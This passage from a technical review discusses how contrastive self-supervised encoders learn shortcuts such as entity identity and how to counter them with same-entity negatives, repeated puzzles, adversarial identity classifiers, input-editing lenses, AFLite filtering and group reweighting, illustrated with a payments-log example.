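A designer can hold any recorded variable fixed, not just the entity. *Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general method. Before each training step, the method picks a value of an unwanted variable, such as one speaker, and takes the anchors, positives and negatives from data with that value. In one version the scoring function also receives the value as an input, while a version that needs less computation omits it.

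On the same 100 hours of speech that van den Oord and colleagues used, the method reduced speaker information substantially and raised phone accuracy slightly:

| Variable held fixed | Phone accuracy | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 93.4% |
| Speaker | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Recording | 64.5% | 71.6% |

The version that needs less computation gave similar results. A linear probe could still identify the speaker out of 251 more than 70 percent of the time, so much of the speaker information remained. Phone accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, against 7.3 points in the 2018 comparison. Tsai and colleagues say their baseline drew negatives from other recordings, but its phone accuracy is close to that of the 2018 default, which also drew them from the anchor's own recording. If their baseline did too, that would explain the small gain.

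The anchor and its negatives can also share a variable broader than the entity. Tsai and colleagues trained one encoder on three collections of photographs. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 50.4 percent, compared with 53.4 percent after training on that collection alone. When all the negatives came from the anchor's own collection, accuracy rose to 57.5 percent. The equivalent for the payments log would be to fill each batch with accounts from one city. The encoder could then no longer use the city code to tell the positive from the negatives, but it could still use the account number and the habits.

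### Repeating puzzles within a batch

In Sokoban, it is hard to specify in advance what the negatives should share, because a program that sees a board for the first time does not know that boxes move and walls do not. Ziarko and colleagues solve this with a small change to how they fill a batch:

1. Choose solved puzzles at random and put each one in the batch $R$ times, where $R$ is called the repetition factor.
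2. For every copy, draw a random state as the anchor and a later state of the same solution as the positive, with short gaps more likely than long ones.
3. For each anchor, use the positives of all the other copies in the batch as negatives.

With $R=1$, this is ordinary contrastive training. With $R=2$, each anchor has one negative from its own solution, usually from a different stage. The loss function stays the same, and the method doesn't require separating walls from boxes by hand.

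The ordinary Sokoban encoder matched states almost perfectly, but its distances corresponded poorly to the number of moves. With repeated puzzles, matching accuracy levelled off below 100 percent because some negatives were now hard to reject, but the distances followed the number of moves much better. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the ordinary encoder put each puzzle in its own tight cluster, while the encoder trained with repeated puzzles placed states from similar stages of different puzzles near each other.

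Ziarko and colleagues also checked that the distance measure predicts the share of puzzles solved. They briefly trained 96 encoders on each of three tasks (two sizes of Sokoban board and the Rubik's Cube), and the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90.

### Results on five puzzles

The encoder guides a search program that solves puzzles by repeatedly expanding the state whose representation is closest to the goal's. The five test puzzles were Sokoban, the Rubik's Cube, a 15-tile sliding puzzle, Digit Jumper, and Lights Out, where pressing a cell switches it and its neighbours on or off. Ziarko and colleagues compared their method with ordinary contrastive training, a network trained on labels to predict the number of moves, and DeepCubeA, an earlier system that learns how far each state is from the goal.

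Their method was among the best on every puzzle and clearly the best on two. The largest gains over ordinary contrastive training came in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, whose layouts stay constant throughout a solution, which is consistent with the theory. The advantage was smaller on the Rubik's Cube, where nothing stays constant. When limited to 6,000 states, the search solved 63 percent of cubes with the new encoder and 54 percent with the ordinary one.

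They then removed the search and had the program always move to the neighbouring state closest to the goal. This solved nearly every instance of four puzzles, including all the scrambled cubes. The solutions were long, averaging 449 moves on the cube, compared with at most 26 for an optimal solution and about 100 for a beginner's method. But ordinary contrastive training averaged 1,830 moves, and the network trained on labels did not solve the cube. On the sliding puzzle, the new method averaged 82 moves, compared with 120 for ordinary contrastive training and 1,054 for the network trained on labels.

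Sokoban was the exception, where the success rate without search was low. Ziarko and colleagues attribute this to dead ends, since a box pushed into a corner cannot come out and a program that only moves forward cannot recover. An encoder can therefore represent progress towards a solution well on average and still miss the few moves that make a solution impossible.

The method also helped on recordings of a robotic hand, where the correlation between distance and time rose from 0.5–0.8 to above 0.9. Ziarko and colleagues say the reason is not fully clear, but they suspect that the hand's starting position, which differs between recordings, acts as a slowly changing context. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses the same repetition factor to train agents that explore without rewards, and reports a further gain in a maze and a robotic arm task.

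### Why an extra negative is not the same as a repeated puzzle

A more obvious design would keep the batch as it is and add one extra negative from the anchor's own solution. Ziarko and colleagues tried this with a random state, the first state and, except on the cube, the last state. None of these variants worked in Sokoban. On the cube, they did well only after the researchers reduced the effect of the extra negatives, and even then only on lightly scrambled cubes.

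Their explanation is that an extra negative has no anchor of its own, so the loss pushes it away from one state without pulling it towards another, and its vector can drift anywhere. When a puzzle appears twice in the batch, every negative is also the positive of some other anchor, which keeps its vector from drifting. In the payments log, the engineer would likewise put two anchor–positive pairs from account 4417 in the same batch instead of adding unpaired windows from that account as negatives.

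### Slow noise on a dot and a pendulum

Gulati and Nemenman studied the choice of negatives under more controlled conditions. They used the 17-frame moving-dot videos described earlier and 60-frame real videos of a swinging pendulum. For the dot, they trained the original study's SimCLR-based model. For the pendulum, they used DySIB, which compresses two frames into a few numbers and predicts the representation of the next two.

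They added noise to every pixel and controlled how quickly it changed:

$$u_t=\alpha\,u_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^{2}}\;e_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is how far a pixel's noise in frame $t$ lies from its average, and $e_t$ is a new random value with an average of zero. The noise is new in every frame if $\alpha$ is 0 and stays fixed for the whole video if $\alpha$ is 1. For values in between, the noise at two moments becomes less similar as the gap between them grows, over a typical time $\tau=-1/\ln\alpha$ called the correlation time. Gulati and Nemenman multiplied the noise by a strength $\sigma$ before adding it to the image.

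When the negatives came from other videos, both models did about as well as supervised networks trained on the true positions or angles, provided the noise changed at every frame. If the noise was fixed, the probe's error rose towards chance level as the noise grew stronger. When the negatives came from other moments of the same video, the error stayed close to that of the supervised networks at every noise strength, even when the noise was fixed.

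When Gulati and Nemenman limited DySIB's representation of the pendulum to two numbers, a working encoder arranged the frames in a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. When the videos had fixed noise and the negatives came from other videos, the ring broke into a separate cluster for each video. The frames within each cluster still traced an arc that reflected the local motion, but the arcs did not line up between videos. The encoder had learned some dynamics, but not in a form that one probe could read across all the videos. Drawing negatives from the same video restored the ring.

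### Noise that lasts about as long as the recording

With same-video negatives, the error still rose as the correlation time of the noise increased from zero, peaked when the correlation time was about the length of the video, and then fell. For a 17-frame video with a correlation time of 17 frames, the noise has a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring frames and 0.39 between the first and last frames. The noise therefore partly indicates how far apart two frames are, and an encoder can use it to reject distant negatives without locating the dot.

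The peak was high only when the noise was strong, and it shrank as videos became longer. The error in excess of the supervised network's fell roughly as a power of the video's length, though Gulati and Nemenman have no theory for this. When negatives came from other videos, the worst error stayed near chance level at every length.

These results are optimistic because Gulati and Nemenman reported the best ones. For the dot, they trained each condition with 50 random settings and reported the setting with the lowest probe error, a choice that requires knowing the true positions. The five best settings gave similar results. For the pendulum, they reported the best point in training, but the final encoders led to the same conclusions.

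In the payments log, an identifier can also last for a large part of an account's history. Suppose that an account's log covers a year and the customer used three phones for about four months each. The phone's identifier would not distinguish between windows from the same phone, but the model could use it to reject most windows from the rest of the year. Restricting the negatives to windows from the same phone would prevent this but leave fewer to choose from.

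### Short, repetitive and periodic sequences

Same-entity negatives work only if the entity's history contains enough variety. A model cannot learn how a pendulum swings from a video of it hanging still, however long the video is. An account with ten payments provides only two non-overlapping windows of five, so an anchor can have at most one negative, and the loss can measure no more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of shared information. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) identifies sampling data that all share one value of a variable as the common difficulty of conditional methods.

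Repetition causes a different problem. The holder of account 4417 buys the same coffee every morning. If Tuesday's purchase is in the positive and Wednesday's is in a negative, the loss pushes apart the representations of two windows that may differ only in their dates. The encoder then has either nothing to learn or a reason to represent the calendar date, which would be a new shortcut. Gulati and Nemenman point out the same risk for periodic motion, where the system returns to the same state each cycle. They suggest limiting each sequence to one period, which for a customer with weekly habits would mean taking all the candidates from one week.

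Speech contains near-duplicates at a much smaller scale, since a single sound usually lasts for several of the encoder's time steps. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) notes that this makes it hard to guarantee that a negative truly differs from the positive. *CCC-wav2vec 2.0* (2022), a method for pretraining speech encoders, clusters the candidate negatives and reduces the influence of those in the positive's cluster. But near-duplicates do not always do visible harm. In the 2018 speech comparison, taking every negative from the anchor's own recording, which lasted little more than a second, still gave 65.2 percent phone accuracy.

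### When someone needs the identity

The fall in speaker accuracy from 93.4 to about 71 percent is useful when the later task is recognising words, but harmful when it is recognising callers. Tsai and colleagues warn that holding the wrong variable constant can remove information that the later task needs. On the payments log, same-account negatives would make it harder to predict a customer's age, because that prediction depends largely on lasting habits.

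The effect is less certain when a static property also governs the dynamics. In Osin and colleagues' simulated pendulum recordings, air resistance is constant within a recording but determines how the swing dies down. Drawing negatives from the same recording would remove the reward for telling recordings apart, but an encoder would still need some information about air resistance to predict the next swing. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

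Training without negatives is another way to keep both kinds of information. Chung and colleagues trained APC to predict future audio frames directly. With a target two steps ahead, its phone error rate was 36.5 percent, compared with 42.1 percent for their best contrastive encoder. It also verified speakers better, with an error rate of 4.1 percent against 5.0 percent. In their experiments, the choice between these two objectives mattered more than the choice of negatives.

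### Mixing the two kinds of negatives

The evidence conflicts on whether all the negatives should come from the same entity. Gulati and Nemenman used only same-entity negatives and came close to the performance of supervised training. Ziarko and colleagues found that using only same-entity negatives made their results worse. A repetition factor of 2 helped on every puzzle they tested, but higher values slightly reduced success in Sokoban and could reduce it considerably on other puzzles.

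The difference may come from what share of the possible states each sequence covers. A moving dot can visit much of its square in one video, so other moments of the video provide most of the contrasts the encoder needs. One solution to a Rubik's Cube visits only a tiny fraction of the possible states. If the encoder compared only states from the same solution, training would do little to make it place different solutions consistently relative to each other, and the search program depends on those distances.

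With a repetition factor of 2 and a batch of 512 pairs, only one of each anchor's 511 negatives comes from its own puzzle. An encoder that recognised only the layout could still reduce the loss from 6.24 to 0.69 nats. Ziarko and colleagues' argument for removing the layout applies only when all the negatives share it. Their practical method probably succeeds because it restores the gradient for temporal dynamics. Probing the representations for wall positions would show how much of the layout remains.

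Experiments on speech give some support for mixing negatives from the same entity with negatives from others. In the 2018 comparison, negatives from several speakers gave almost the same phone accuracy as negatives from the anchor's recording alone, as long as the mixture included that recording. Chung and colleagues obtained lower phone errors at three of four distances when they replaced nine same-utterance negatives with all the other frames in a batch of eight utterances. That change also gave the encoder many more negatives and several targets at once, so the mixture may not be what lowered the errors.

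Computation time can also influence the choice. For $N$ sequences of length $T$, the number of comparisons grows as $TN^{2}$ with negatives from other sequences and as $T^{2}N$ with negatives from the same one. With 256 videos of 17 frames, same-video negatives require about one fifteenth as many comparisons. The reduction in training time was smaller in Gulati and Nemenman's runs, from about 200 seconds to 120, because comparing vectors is only part of the work.

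Gulati and Nemenman suggest varying the mixture during training according to what the designer knows about the unwanted features, but leave this to future work. On the payments log, an engineer could start with two pairs from each account in every batch and increase that number while running the identity and dynamics probes. If the dynamics probe stopped improving while the prediction of age got worse, further same-account negatives would be removing useful information.

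## Adversarial training and adversarial filtering

Drawing negatives from the same account stops the encoder from rejecting them by account number. Adversarial methods also aim to prevent such shortcuts, but they use a second model to look for whatever makes the task easy. The engineer can use that model to change the encoder's representation, its input or the dataset. Changing the representation usually requires an entity label for every window, while changing the input or the dataset can also act on shortcuts that nobody has identified.

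### Training the encoder against an identity classifier

To change the representation, the engineer adds a second network, called the adversary, that tries to name the account from the encoder's output. The adversary learns in the ordinary way, by lowering its cross-entropy loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$. The encoder learns to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_N-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}},$$

so it benefits both from matching windows correctly and from making the adversary fail. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Gradient reversal, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, trains both networks in a single pass. A layer between them leaves the vectors unchanged on the way to the adversary, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The update that helps the adversary name the account therefore pushes the encoder to hide it.

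In their survey of EEG methods, Li and colleagues treat adversarial training as one of the main ways to make a model work on new people. They cite an ordinary network from which researchers could tell 40 people apart with 62.6 percent accuracy.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters in contrastive pretraining because InfoNCE rewards the same identity information that the adversary penalises. If the adversary is perfect and the negatives come from random accounts, each nat of identity information adds $\lambda$ nats to the encoder's loss through the adversarial term and lowers the InfoNCE term by at most one nat. When $\lambda$ is 1 or more, storing identity for its own sake therefore never reduces the total loss.

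With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 256 candidates, storing the account number lowers the InfoNCE loss by 5.53 nats and adds a penalty of 4.61, a net gain of 0.92. Storing only the customer's favourite merchant, one of 200, lowers the loss by 4.85 nats and adds a penalty of 2.65, a net gain of 2.20. A penalty that is too weak can therefore lead the model to replace a precise identifier with a coarser one.

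### Why fooling one adversary proves little

If $Z$ is the encoder's output and $C$ the entity, every adversary satisfies

$$I(Z;C)\ \ge\ H(C)-\ell_{\text{adv}},$$

with equality only for a perfect one. The adversary's success puts a lower limit on how much identity information the output contains, but its failure doesn't put an upper limit on it. With 10,000 accounts, an adversary that only guesses has a loss of 9.21 nats. The lower limit is then zero, even if the output contains the whole account number in a form the adversary cannot use.

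Such forms are easy to construct. Suppose the encoder has two outputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outputs are equal for customers in one city and different for customers in another. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy cannot achieve a lower loss than guessing, but a network with a hidden layer can identify the city every time. In the speech experiment described earlier, normalisation similarly hid the speaker from a linear probe but not from a nonlinear one.

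The encoder can also raise the adversary's loss by making it predict the wrong account with high confidence. If the encoder swaps the vectors of accounts 4417 and 9051, the loss rises sharply, although the two accounts remain just as easy to tell apart. The adversary will learn the swap with enough training, but training may stop first. A fair test therefore freezes the encoder and trains new probes of several kinds from scratch.

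Inserra, Chalmeti and colleagues (2026) used gradient reversal to train an EEG emotion classifier in *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals*, but they write that a low score from one identity classifier does not establish that a representation is independent of the person. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that adversarial training reduced but did not completely remove demographic information in representations of text, as Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

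### Subject-aware contrastive learning

In *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals*, Cheng, Goh and colleagues (2020) added an adversary that predicts which person a recording came from to contrastive pretraining with InfoNCE. Each positive pair was two distorted copies of the same short recording. They alternated between updating the encoder and updating the adversary, holding the other fixed, instead of reversing gradients. The encoder's penalty was $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct person, so it is also lowest when the adversary is confidently wrong.

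They pretrained on EEG from 90 people who moved their fists or feet or imagined doing so. The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers on 16 other people. Guessing gives 25 percent in the first two columns, which cover four imagined movements, and 6.25 percent in the last column.

| Pretraining | Movement, classifier trained on the 90 people | Movement, classifier trained on the 16 people | Identity |
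|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 36.3% | 32.9% | 55.9% |
| Ordinary contrastive | 49.4% | 46.6% | 88.6% |
| Negatives from the same person | 49.9% | 46.4% | 68.4% |
| Adversary | 49.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |

Both changes made people harder to identify, though still easier than with an untrained network. Same-person negatives removed more identity information than the adversary did, and they didn't require training a second network. But only the adversary improved movement accuracy in the second column, by 3.7 points. Movement accuracy in the first column barely changed.

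The large pool of negatives may explain why so little changed. Cheng and colleagues compared each anchor with about 24,000 stored examples, of which about 270 would come from the same person as the anchor if sampling was even. Recognising the person would lower the loss from 10.1 to about 5.6 nats, but the encoder had to use other features to lower it further. Identity alone was therefore not enough to solve the task, whereas it could be in a payments log with thousands of accounts.

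The adversary helped more when labels were scarce. A classifier trained on labels from 4 people did about as well as a supervised network trained from scratch on labels from 16.

On heart recordings, with the adversarial penalty at full strength ($\lambda=1$), balanced accuracy at classifying heartbeat types was 64.3 percent, compared with 66.3 percent without an adversary. At a hundredth of that strength it was 69.8 percent, and identity accuracy fell only from 84.7 to 82.9 percent. Cheng and colleagues explain that the features that distinguish heartbeats are closely tied to the person, so removing identity also removes useful information. However, the differences in accuracy may be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was 5 to 8 points.

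### DEFT: separating the person from the task

*DEFT* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that keeps identity information but tries to separate it from the rest. The paper applies it while fine-tuning four EEG encoders that were pretrained mainly by masked or token prediction rather than contrastively. A small added network splits the encoder's output into a "style" part, meant to hold information about the person, and a "content" part, meant to hold information for the task. The network estimates each part after subtracting some of its current estimate of the other, and the final classifier uses only the content part.

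Part of the training relies on the difference between static and changing features. If $\operatorname{Var}(S)$ and $\operatorname{Var}(C)$ measure how much style and content vary over the course of a recording, the loss includes weighted versions of

$$\max\bigl(0,\;m+\operatorname{Var}(S)-\operatorname{Var}(C)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\operatorname{Var}(S).$$

The first term requires content to vary more than style by a margin $m$, and the second keeps style constant. A contrastive loss pulls together the style vectors of each person's recordings, and a reconstruction loss penalizes information lost in the split.

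DEFT raised balanced accuracy by an average of 4.6 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 7.5) across 24 combinations of encoder and dataset. No person was in both the training and test sets. The table shows three ways of fine-tuning the encoder CBraMod to recognise nine emotions.

| Fine-tuning | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% |
| Gradient reversal | 55.7% |
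| DEFT | 60.1% |

On a movement task, DEFT reached 55.8 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for gradient reversal and 48.1 percent for an ordinary added network of the same size, so DEFT's extra parameters do not explain its gain.

The evidence that DEFT separates the person from the task is much weaker. Deng and colleagues used a linear probe to identify people from the content and from the style, and in five of six settings the two accuracies differed by less than 2.5 points. On the emotion data, accuracy was 92.1 percent from the content and 94.5 percent from the style. On the movement data, it was 82.2 and 82.5 percent. The gap was larger only on a depression dataset, with 6.3 percent from the content and 20.0 percent from the style.

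These results are not surprising, because no term in the loss directly penalises identity information in the content. The probes may also understate how much identity information the content holds. Both parts keep the original differences between groups of channels, and the classifier receives them, but the probes used averages over those groups, which cancel the differences. DEFT clearly helps with classification, but more likely because it organises the representation better than because it removes identity.

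On a payments log, the variance terms would suit fraud detection because a burst of purchases changes over time, unlike an account number. They would suit age prediction less well, because the relevant habits are stable. Deng and colleagues likewise recommend adjusting the strength of these terms when the target is a lasting trait.

### A lens that hides easy features

The adversary can instead alter the input. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, placed a small image-editing network, which they call a lens, in front of the encoder. The encoder learns to solve the pretext task on the edited images, while the lens $L$ learns to make that task harder by minimising

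$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretext}}+\beta\sum_i\lVert x_i-L(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalises changes to the image, so the lens mainly makes small edits that most reduce the encoder's performance. Implicit feature modification is similar but changes the encoded vectors.

They first tested the lens on shortcuts planted in CIFAR-10 photographs, using a non-contrastive task in which the encoder predicts how far a picture has been rotated. When the encoder was trained on clean pictures and then frozen, a linear classifier on top of it recognised objects with 81.8 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 17.8 percent when every picture contained a small arrow that gave away its orientation, and adding the lens raised it to 76.8 percent. With artificial colour fringes as the shortcut, accuracy was 19.3 percent without the lens and 73.5 percent with it.

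They then trained encoders on ImageNet with four pretext tasks. The table shows the lens's most prominent edits and a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising objects.

| Pretext task | What the lens changed | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Watermarks, text, heads and feet of animals | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| Matching altered copies of an image | Overall colour | 43.7% | 46.1% |
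| Relative position of patches | Colour fringes at edges | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| Reordering shuffled patches | Colours near the image border | 37.2% | 40.9% |

The second task uses an older type of contrastive loss, which requires each copy of an image to lie closer to its partner than to other images. The lens revealed that overall colour was enough to match the copies. In the third task, it revealed the same colour fringes that Doersch and colleagues had discovered by inspecting matches. Minderer and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ for each task and reported the best accuracy, so the gains are somewhat optimistic.

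The lens may also remove useful features. An animal's head, for example, reveals which way up a picture is, but it also helps to identify the animal. The final representation therefore joins the encoder's outputs for the edited and unedited images. In most experiments, the encoder also trained on both versions.

The results with SimCLR, which uses InfoNCE, were mixed. The lens lowered the standard ImageNet object recognition score at every strength. The score without it was 68.9 percent. The lens mostly blurred images and weakened their colours, much as SimCLR's hand-designed augmentations already do. Without those augmentations, the lens helped, but not enough to beat standard SimCLR. On 19 other tasks, the lens raised the average score from 48.8 to 51.5. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) later applied the idea to supervised learning by training a classifier on adversarially altered images.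 The paper describes the original lens as suited to local shortcuts such as logos.

The penalty on changes limits which identifiers a lens can remove. In the patch-position task, the lens could not replace the standard adjustment of each patch's colours, probably because shifting the colour of a whole patch incurs too large a penalty. A fixed background that fills a video frame would be similarly hard to remove. In a payments log, an account number is a small part of each event, so the penalty for editing it might be small, whereas hiding a preference for cafés would mean rewriting many purchases. As with randomisation, the lens would also have to give the two windows of a pair different account numbers.

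### Removing easy examples with AFLite

Adversarial filtering leaves each example as it is and removes those that a simple model finds too easy. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the best-known method, AFLite, and Le Bras and colleagues later tested it more widely. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on a small part of the labelled data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a vector.
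2. Divide the remaining examples at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other. Repeat this many times with new divisions.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that their scores exceed a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

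Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a collection of 550,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the 182,000 pairs that remained and tested it on HANS, a set of pairs that penalises reliance on shared wording. In the cases below, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it. The columns separate hypotheses that reuse the words in any order, repeat an unbroken stretch of the premise, or repeat a complete phrase from it.

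| Training data | Any order | Unbroken stretch | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 pairs kept by AFLite | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on a third of the data, chosen this way, gave better results than training on all of it. On other language tests, filtering made little difference, with small gains on some and small losses on others.

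Filtering was much less successful for photographs. Le Bras and colleagues trained a classifier on a filtered 40 percent of ImageNet and tested it on unusual images. It reached 10.4 percent accuracy, compared with 8.5 percent after training on a random 40 percent and 20.6 percent after training on the full dataset. Filtering was better than random selection, but not by enough to make up for the discarded data.

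Le Bras and colleagues also used stricter filtering to create a harder benchmark. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6 percent on the original SNLI to 62.6 percent on the filtered version. When RoBERTa was given only the hypothesis, its accuracy fell from 72.0 to 48.5 percent. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent. They acknowledge that the method may discard examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

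### Objections to filtering

Bowman and Dahl (2021) develop this objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* If the filtering model has mastered a skill that the task requires, filtering removes the examples that test that skill. They add that a new model can then score well merely by making different mistakes from the filtering model, because filtering has removed the examples that would expose those mistakes.

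In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these concerns by filtering the evaluation data of four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. On one dataset, where most models had scored between 80 and 90 percent, none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of models also depended on which model was used as the filter. When the filter came from the same pretrained model as the model being evaluated, all but the weakest models fell several places and none rose.

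Stronger filters also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. But AFLite removed most of the points that Le Bras and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled in artificial data, so its effect on label errors seems to depend on the dataset.

These objections mainly concern benchmarks. A training set doesn't have to rank models fairly, but discarding examples of a necessary skill could still harm the model trained on it.

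Later evidence favours filters that target known cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) compares AFLite with an audit of six surface features in TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give truthful answers. With 476 answer pairs left, surface features separated true from false answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the audit. The comparison gives the audit an advantage because it measures leakage with the same features the audit used for filtering. AFLite might have removed other cues that this measure cannot detect.

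### What filtering would mean for contrastive pairs

All the AFLite results above come from labelled examples, and contrastive pretraining needs a different procedure. The filter would remove every positive pair if it treated each pair of windows as an example, labelled "match" or "no match", and dropped the pairs that an identifier-only model classifies correctly. On the payments log, that model labels two windows a match whenever their account numbers agree, so it correctly classifies every positive pair and every negative from another account. Only negatives from the anchor's own account would remain.

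The filter should therefore keep the positives and act on the negatives. Each negative $x_j^-$ can receive a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ell_w=-\log\frac{f(x^{+},c)}{f(x^{+},c)+\sum_j w_j\,f(x_j^{-},c)}.$$

A negative's weight is 0 if the identifier-only model rejects it with certainty, and 1 if the model scores it the same as the positive. When the identifier is the account number, only negatives from the anchor's own account have nonzero weight, so filtering gives the same loss as drawing negatives from the same entity.

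This approach would waste most of its computation. With random negatives, most anchors have none from their own account, so their loss would be zero. Only about one anchor in 40 would contribute to training the encoder. Drawing negatives directly from the same account avoids this.

Filtering might be more useful for identifiers that the engineer cannot list. A filtering model given only the count of each merchant category in a window, without order or timing, could recognise many customers by their habits, and the weighted loss would then favour negatives with similar habits. The restricted negatives that Han and colleagues used for payment histories follow a similar principle. However, a burst of electronics purchases also changes the counts, so the filter would discard some comparisons that could have helped the encoder learn about fraud. Giving the filtering model the order of events would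 make this worse, because the filter would also discard comparisons that the model gets right by using temporal dynamics.

AFLite uses linear classifiers, but a linear classifier that receives two account numbers side by side cannot check whether they are equal. The classifier needs a feature that compares the two windows, such as the elementwise product of their vectors.

### Reweighting and last-layer retraining

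When the training data have labels for both the task and the suspected shortcut, an engineer can rebalance the data without an adversary. Suppose a bank has 100 fraudulent windows, 90 of them from city 07, and 100 ordinary windows, 10 of them from city 07. A classifier that flags every window from city 07 is right 90 percent of the time. Group reweighting gives equal total weight to each of the four combinations of city (07 or other) and label. The classifier is right on two of these groups and wrong on the other two, so its weighted accuracy is 50 percent, no better than guessing.

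Each window in the small groups now counts nine times as much as one in the large groups, and a large network may memorise those few windows. The engineer can instead discard windows until all the groups are the same size, which here would leave only 40 of the 200. Le Bras and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which Sagawa and colleagues favour discarding data for networks with many parameters.

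Last-layer retraining retrains only the final classifier on the balanced data and keeps the encoder frozen. It takes little compute, and it can work when the encoder represents both the city and the pattern of purchases but the original classifier relied on the city. If the encoder did not learn the pattern during pretraining, a new final layer cannot recover it. The EEG audit by Lin and colleagues gives some indirect support for freezing the encoder, since fine-tuning all of it rarely improved accuracy. But they did not balance the groups, so the audit did not fully test last-layer retraining.

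Another option is to create the missing combinations. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trains classifiers on images that have been realistically altered to change a model's prediction. On Waterbirds, where the type of bird usually matches the background, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 12 percent compared with standard training. The bank could similarly put the late-night purchases from account 9051 into histories from other cities, as long as the resulting histories were believable.

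Reweighting does not work in contrastive pretraining if each account is its own group. An encoder that reads the account number has almost no loss on any account, so there is little left to reduce however the accounts are weighted.
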